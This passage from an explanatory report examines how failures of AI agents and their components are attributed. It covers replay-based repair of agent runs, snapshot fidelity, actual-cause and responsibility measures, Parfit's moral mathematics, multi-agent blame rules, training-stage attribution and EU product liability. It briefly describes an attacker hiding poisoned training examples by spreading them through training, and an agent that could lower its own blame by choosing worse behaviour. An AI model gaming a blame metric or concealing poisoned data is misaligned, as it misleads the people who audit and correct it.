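A successful repair shows that changing one action was enough to save the run, but the original mistake may lie elsewhere. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Having the agent read the policy can save the run, and so can correcting the refund. They consider saving the run the right standard for an operator, who wants to know whether a correction works. But an engineer who corrects only the refund can expect the agent to make the same mistake with the next customer.

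A model can repair a run without having the information the agent needed. In 33 of the 62 failures, part of that information was in images. Two of the 13 models couldn't see images, yet they scored +42.4 and +39.4 on these failures, close to the average of +39.3 for all the models. Often a model only had to have the agent open an image it had ignored.

An unsuccessful repair doesn't show that the corrected step was blameless either, because another mistake may still make the run fail. The average score was only +13.4 on 13 runs whose final records contained three or more kinds of error, compared with +73.5 on 12 runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

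### Snapshots that only look identical

Replay assumes that the restored state is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the saved data was identical. A fixed script then continued each run in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

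With a tool-failure rate of 5 per cent, the restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 cases. With a rate of 20 per cent, it diverged in 20 of the 24. The snapshot had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, so the restored run started the stream from the beginning while the live run continued from where it was. When the researchers saved and restored the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the live ones.

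Two obvious checks missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, because they started from the same wrong position. The final grade never changed either, because the script retried each tool until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't measured whether such differences would affect a language model's behavior, so their work doesn't show that earlier replay studies reached wrong conclusions.

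Rebuilding a state by repeating every recorded action from the start, with the same random seed, matched the live run in all 24 cases. Canale and Soulis also restore their runs by repeating the recorded actions, and they check that every result is identical to the original. Their tools involve no randomness, so chance shouldn't make a repeated run differ from the original. Such differences are harder to avoid with models that a company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three identical requests to one such model with the same seed, and none reproduced the earlier response. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its responses.

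Some of an agent's actions, such as emailing a customer or moving money, have effects outside the computer that can't be undone. An engineer therefore needs a simulated copy of the tools before she can replay the run.

### A standard of evidence and its cost

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim with an experiment. The researcher would freeze a running system, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and let the same agent continue. They could correct an earlier error, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source.

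Changing only the history doesn't undo any changes the error made to the world. If an agent has refunded the wrong order and the researcher edits the history to show the right one, the history no longer matches the shop's records. To measure the full effect of the error, she has to restart the run from a point before the error.

The proposal also calls for a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate run with an unedited history. If the explanation depends on exactly what happened in one run, the restored run should match the original step by step. If the explanation is about how often the agent fails, the success rates should agree within a margin the researcher sets in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed reports such a measurement.

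They don't estimate how much computation the standard requires, but the controls and repeats require a lot. Testing every step of a 66-step run, with five continuations after each correction and five for each control, takes 660 continuations. If these average half the length of the run, they use as much computation as 330 full runs. Checking that the restored states are accurate takes additional computation.

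Explaining a general pattern takes even more runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp outline an experiment, which nobody has run, to find out why agents do worse late in long tasks. It would run eight versions of the history from each of 288 starting states, with three repeats, for a total of 6,912 continuations for one model. Even then, it could reliably detect only effects of about 8 to 10 points or more.

Under the proposal, researchers can use a method that takes less compute, such as a judge that reads logs, if they have tested it against the results of real interventions and report how often it is wrong. An engineer with one failed run can use the log to pick three likely steps and replay only those, which takes 30 continuations instead of 660.

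## How is blame divided when several components cause a harm together?

Testing for blame by correcting one component at a time can fail to assign blame to any of them. Suppose a home system has two agents that can switch on an electric heater, one based on a timetable and the other on the room temperature. Someone leaves a towel on the heater, both agents send the switch-on command at the same moment, and the towel catches fire. Keeping either agent idle would not have prevented the fire, because the other's command would still have started it.

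A common test counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test neither agent caused the fire, although it plainly came from what they did. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined because more than one thing would have been enough on its own to produce it. The test is the leave-one-out method applied to a single event, and it fails here for the same reason that the method gave two identical solvers a score of zero each.

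### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition of causation that can handle overdetermination. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain it and build on it. The definition describes a situation with variables, such as whether each agent sent its command, and with equations for how they affect one another. An event is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

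- The event and the outcome both happened.
- For some setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on the event. With the event in place, the outcome must still happen under this setting, even if any of the variables that carry the effect return to the values they really had.
- No part of the event is superfluous.

In the setting where the temperature agent stays idle, the fire depends on the timetable agent's command, which makes that command a cause. By the same reasoning, the temperature agent's command is also a cause.

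The second half of the middle condition matters when one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy never misses, so his rock would have shattered it otherwise. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the outcome would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw seems to be a cause. But his rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails the condition, while Suzy's meets it.

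### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern then measure how close a cause came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one more vote could change it, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Each agent in the heater example has a degree of 1/2, because only one other agent has to change.

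These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. They total 6 in the close election and about 1.8 in the unanimous one. In the train price example, correcting any one of the planner, the solver or the checker would have corrected the answer, so each has a degree of 1. Someone who has to split a bill among the makers of these components could divide each degree by the total, but that rule doesn't follow from the degrees themselves.

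Engineers can also use the measure to find weak points. A component with a degree of 1 for a system's success is a single point of failure. If three components can each do the same job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system still works if any two fail.

The measure is difficult to apply because its result depends on what counts as a single change. Suppose five of the voters in the 11–0 election always follow one party leader, and we use one variable for the leader's instruction. Changing that instruction is one change, and it makes each of the other six voters decisive, so their degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later treatment of the measure, has a similar case, in which a voter splitting a block of votes 4–4 counts as one change. An engineer whose system contains five copies of one model has to decide whether to count them as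 five components or one.

The choice of permitted settings also matters. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may consider a case where Billy throws and misses. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2. A defender can reply that the method makes such choices explicit. This is useful because people who disagree about blame can find the variable or setting they disagree about, although it doesn't settle who is right.

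A more serious worry is that the degree falls as more participants join in. If ten agents had all sent the command to the heater, each would have a degree of only 1/10, although each did the same thing as before. Chockler and Halpern don't present the degree as a measure of moral wrong. They deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and say that judging Truman's decision to drop the atom bombs would require both.

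### Parfit's rescue missions

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing a joint effect into equal shares can lead people to do the wrong thing. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. Four people are ready to do this without you, and you could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself.

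If you join, five people save a hundred lives, and your equal share is 20. Since 20 is more than the 10 you could otherwise save, the equal-share view implies that you should join, and those ten people die needlessly. We could repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever the others lose when you join. The other four people's shares each fall from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20, so your contribution is 0.

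In a second case, only three others are available, so the miners die without you, but you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so even on the repaired view you should leave, although 50 more people would then die than if you stayed. To get this case right, we must also credit you with the 75 lives that you enable the others to save. Each rescuer then counts as saving all hundred miners, so the credit is no longer divided into shares. Parfit concludes that we should compare what would happen if we did each act.

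The Shapley value also gives each of the five rescuers 20 lives, because their contributions are identical. Leave-one-out gives the right figures for your decision, 0 lives in the first case and 100 in the second. Parfit's objection therefore applies to using Shapley values to decide where a component should work. It doesn't show that equal shares are a bad way to divide a reward after the rescue.

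Leave-one-out assigns no blame to any component when a harm is overdetermined. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He says an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the fire, this group is the two heater agents and excludes an agent that only controls the lights.

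Sometimes there is no single smallest group. When five people stand on the platform, the rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, so ten different pairs each count as a smallest group. Parfit deals with such cases by considering what people know, and holds that someone who believes enough others are already helping has no moral reason to join them.

In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one press, but together the presses cause severe pain. If 500 presses are enough to make the pain severe, each torturer's degree of responsibility for it is only 1/501. Parfit holds that each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself, so on his view a low degree of responsibility is no excuse.

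Parfit accepts that people disagree about whether a torturer acts wrongly if he presses the button alone, when natural causes have already put the victims in pain. Parfit is inclined to think he does, but prefers to base his argument on what the group does because fewer people would dispute it.

### What a blame rule can satisfy

Blame also needs dividing when a team performs badly over many runs. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study agents that share a goal and make a series of decisions. They divide the gap between the team's average result and the best it could have achieved. To do this, they measure how much the result would improve if only one group within the team switched to its best behaviour, and they base each agent's blame on these improvements rather than on the effect of removing the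 agent.

An invented planner and solver show why this is hard. The planner writes poor plans, and the solver can follow them or ignore them.

| | Solver follows the plan | Solver ignores the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Poor plan | 40 | 60 |
| Good plan | 100 | 60 |

The best possible score is 100, so the team loses 60 points when the solver follows the poor plans and 40 when it ignores them. Three rules divide these losses as follows.

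| Rule | Following: planner | Following: solver | Ignoring: planner | Ignoring: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Marginal contribution | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 30 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

When the solver ignores the poor plans, the team's score rises from 40 to 60, but its blame under the Shapley value doubles because the solver would also ignore a good plan. An agent minimizing its own blame would go back to following poor plans.

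Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the points it could have gained by itself. When the solver follows the plans, the two agents' blame adds up to 80 points, more than the 60 lost. When the solver ignores the plans, neither agent can improve the score alone, so neither is blamed for the 40 points lost.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame can meet three of Shapley's conditions (efficiency, symmetry and null player) and also ensure that an agent's blame doesn't rise when the agent changes to behaviour that gives the team an equal or better result.

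The conflict appears if we change one number in the example, so that the solver also scores 60 when it follows a poor plan. If the solver follows the plans, improving the planner recovers all 40 lost points and improving the solver adds nothing, so the solver gets no blame under the null player condition. If the solver ignores the plans, improving either agent alone recovers nothing and improving both recovers 40, so each gets 20 under efficiency and symmetry. Ignoring the plans therefore raises the solver's blame from 0 to 20 while the team's score stays at 60, which the further requirement forbids.

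Their own rule, average participation, gives up efficiency and keeps a weaker form of the further requirement. It divides the points each possible group could gain among the members that matter, then averages over the groups. In the example, the solver's blame falls when the score improves, as it should, but the rule assigns only 13.3 of the 40 lost points to the components.

Simulations showed the same trade-off. In one, four agents always took the upper of two paths, and the team earned a reward only if enough of them took the lower one. Marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the team's loss when one agent was enough, but assigned no blame when two were needed. Under average participation, total blame never exceeded the loss, but it fell as more agents had to change together.

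Blame is also uncertain when an investigator has only an estimate of how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Their cautious method gives an agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. In tests, it never over-blamed an agent, whereas relying on the best estimate usually did. But as the uncertainty grew, the cautious method left more of the loss unassigned.

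These rules all measure average performance, but a component that usually behaves well can still cause one serious accident. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a new definition of an actual cause for particular events in a single run. This is closer to the problem of finding the step that made a run fail.

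### Causing a harm and answering for it

These calculations don't determine who should be held accountable for a harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe accountability as justifying one's decisions and facing the consequences. The companies that build or deploy a component can do both. A retriever or a prompt can do neither, and a language model can write a justification but can't pay compensation.

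Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect her act to have, given what she believes beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that his shot would kill.

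Blame may depend on what a person ought to have believed. A doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that it is dangerous for such patients, has no blame relative to his actual beliefs, but a lawyer might argue that he should have known and should have checked. The same argument applies to an engineer who connects an agent to a heater without reading about known hazards.

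A harm can be overdetermined among components but not among people. Each heater agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the fire. Suppose one company gave both agents control of the heater without requiring a check that nothing was on it. The check would have prevented the fire, so the company's decision has a degree of responsibility of 1.

### Stages of training

Sometimes the fault is in the model itself, and the question is which part of its training put it there. Developers usually train a model in stages, such as pretraining on a broad collection of data followed by fine-tuning for a particular use, and different companies may run them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage as

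performance of the final model − performance if training had skipped that stage's updates.

Retraining a model without each stage would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates each stage's effect instead. Training changes a model's parameters in many small updates. For each update in a stage, the method records the change in parameters, estimates how later updates would have enlarged or reduced it, and uses the gradient to convert the result into a change in performance. The stage's score is the sum of these changes in performance. The calculation includes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

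In a simple test, the researchers removed every handwritten 4 from a set of training images, then inserted a single 4 at one training step. The method correctly gave that step a large positive effect on recognizing 4s. They then trained other models in three stages and compared the method's estimate of each stage's effect with the result of retraining without that stage. The table gives the correlations.

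| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Eight of the nine correlations are higher than those of an adapted earlier method. But each correlation compares the effects of one stage across different test examples, so it doesn't show that the method ranks the stages correctly against each other.

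The researchers also used the scores to choose which training stages to skip. A model trained to recognize blonde hair had also learned to link hair colour with gender. They divided its training into ten stages and retrained it without the two that seemed to strengthen the link most. The log-likelihood that it would predict gender instead of hair colour fell by 0.113. Skipping the stage that seemed to weaken the link most raised that log-likelihood by 0.086, so the scores correctly predicted the direction of both changes.

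The method works less well for early stages. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that grows exponentially with the amount of training after the stage begins. Pretraining comes first, so its effect may be the hardest to estimate. The method also needs a full record of training, and it is still unknown whether it can work for very large models.

Overdetermination is a problem here too. If pretraining and fine-tuning both teach a model the same bias, skipping either one alone may leave the bias in place, so neither stage will seem to matter. An attacker can also hide harmful examples by spreading them evenly through training. In a test of this, the method still detected the poisoned batches but distinguished them less clearly from the rest.

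### Product liability in the European Union

The law has to decide who pays even when nobody can divide the blame. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) sets common rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules it replaces. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until that date to put it into national law. A claimant will rely on her own country's version, so she needs to check that as well as the directive.

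DataGuidance (2024), a legal information service, reports that the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. An agent that behaves well on its own could therefore still be legally defective.

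The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component caused the product's defect and the product's maker controlled how the component was built in or connected. If someone else connects the component outside the control of the product's maker, the component's maker is liable, provided that the component itself counts as a product.

Suppose the fire did €30,000 of damage, and the company that sold the home system had bought the two agents from different suppliers. If a court holds all three companies liable, it can make them jointly and severally liable, so the family can claim the full €30,000 from any one of them. The family doesn't have to work out each company's share, and it doesn't lose money if one of them is bankrupt. Each supplier might argue that the fire would have started without its agent, but whether that succeeds depends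 on how the court understands causation. The argument wouldn't help the company that sold the whole system, since its product switched on the heater either way.

A company that pays the full sum may try to recover part of it from the others, and the companies must then divide the blame. They can settle some of this division beforehand by contract. For example, a very small software supplier and the product's maker can agree that the maker won't seek repayment from the supplier.

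Changes to a product can also move liability. A company that substantially alters a product outside the original maker's control, then puts it on the market, becomes liable unless the damage came from a part that the alteration didn't affect. If a court treated fine-tuning as a substantial alteration, the company that fine-tuned the model would have a strong reason to show that the fault came from pretraining. An estimate of each stage's effect could then become evidence, although the current method is least reliable for the earliest stages.
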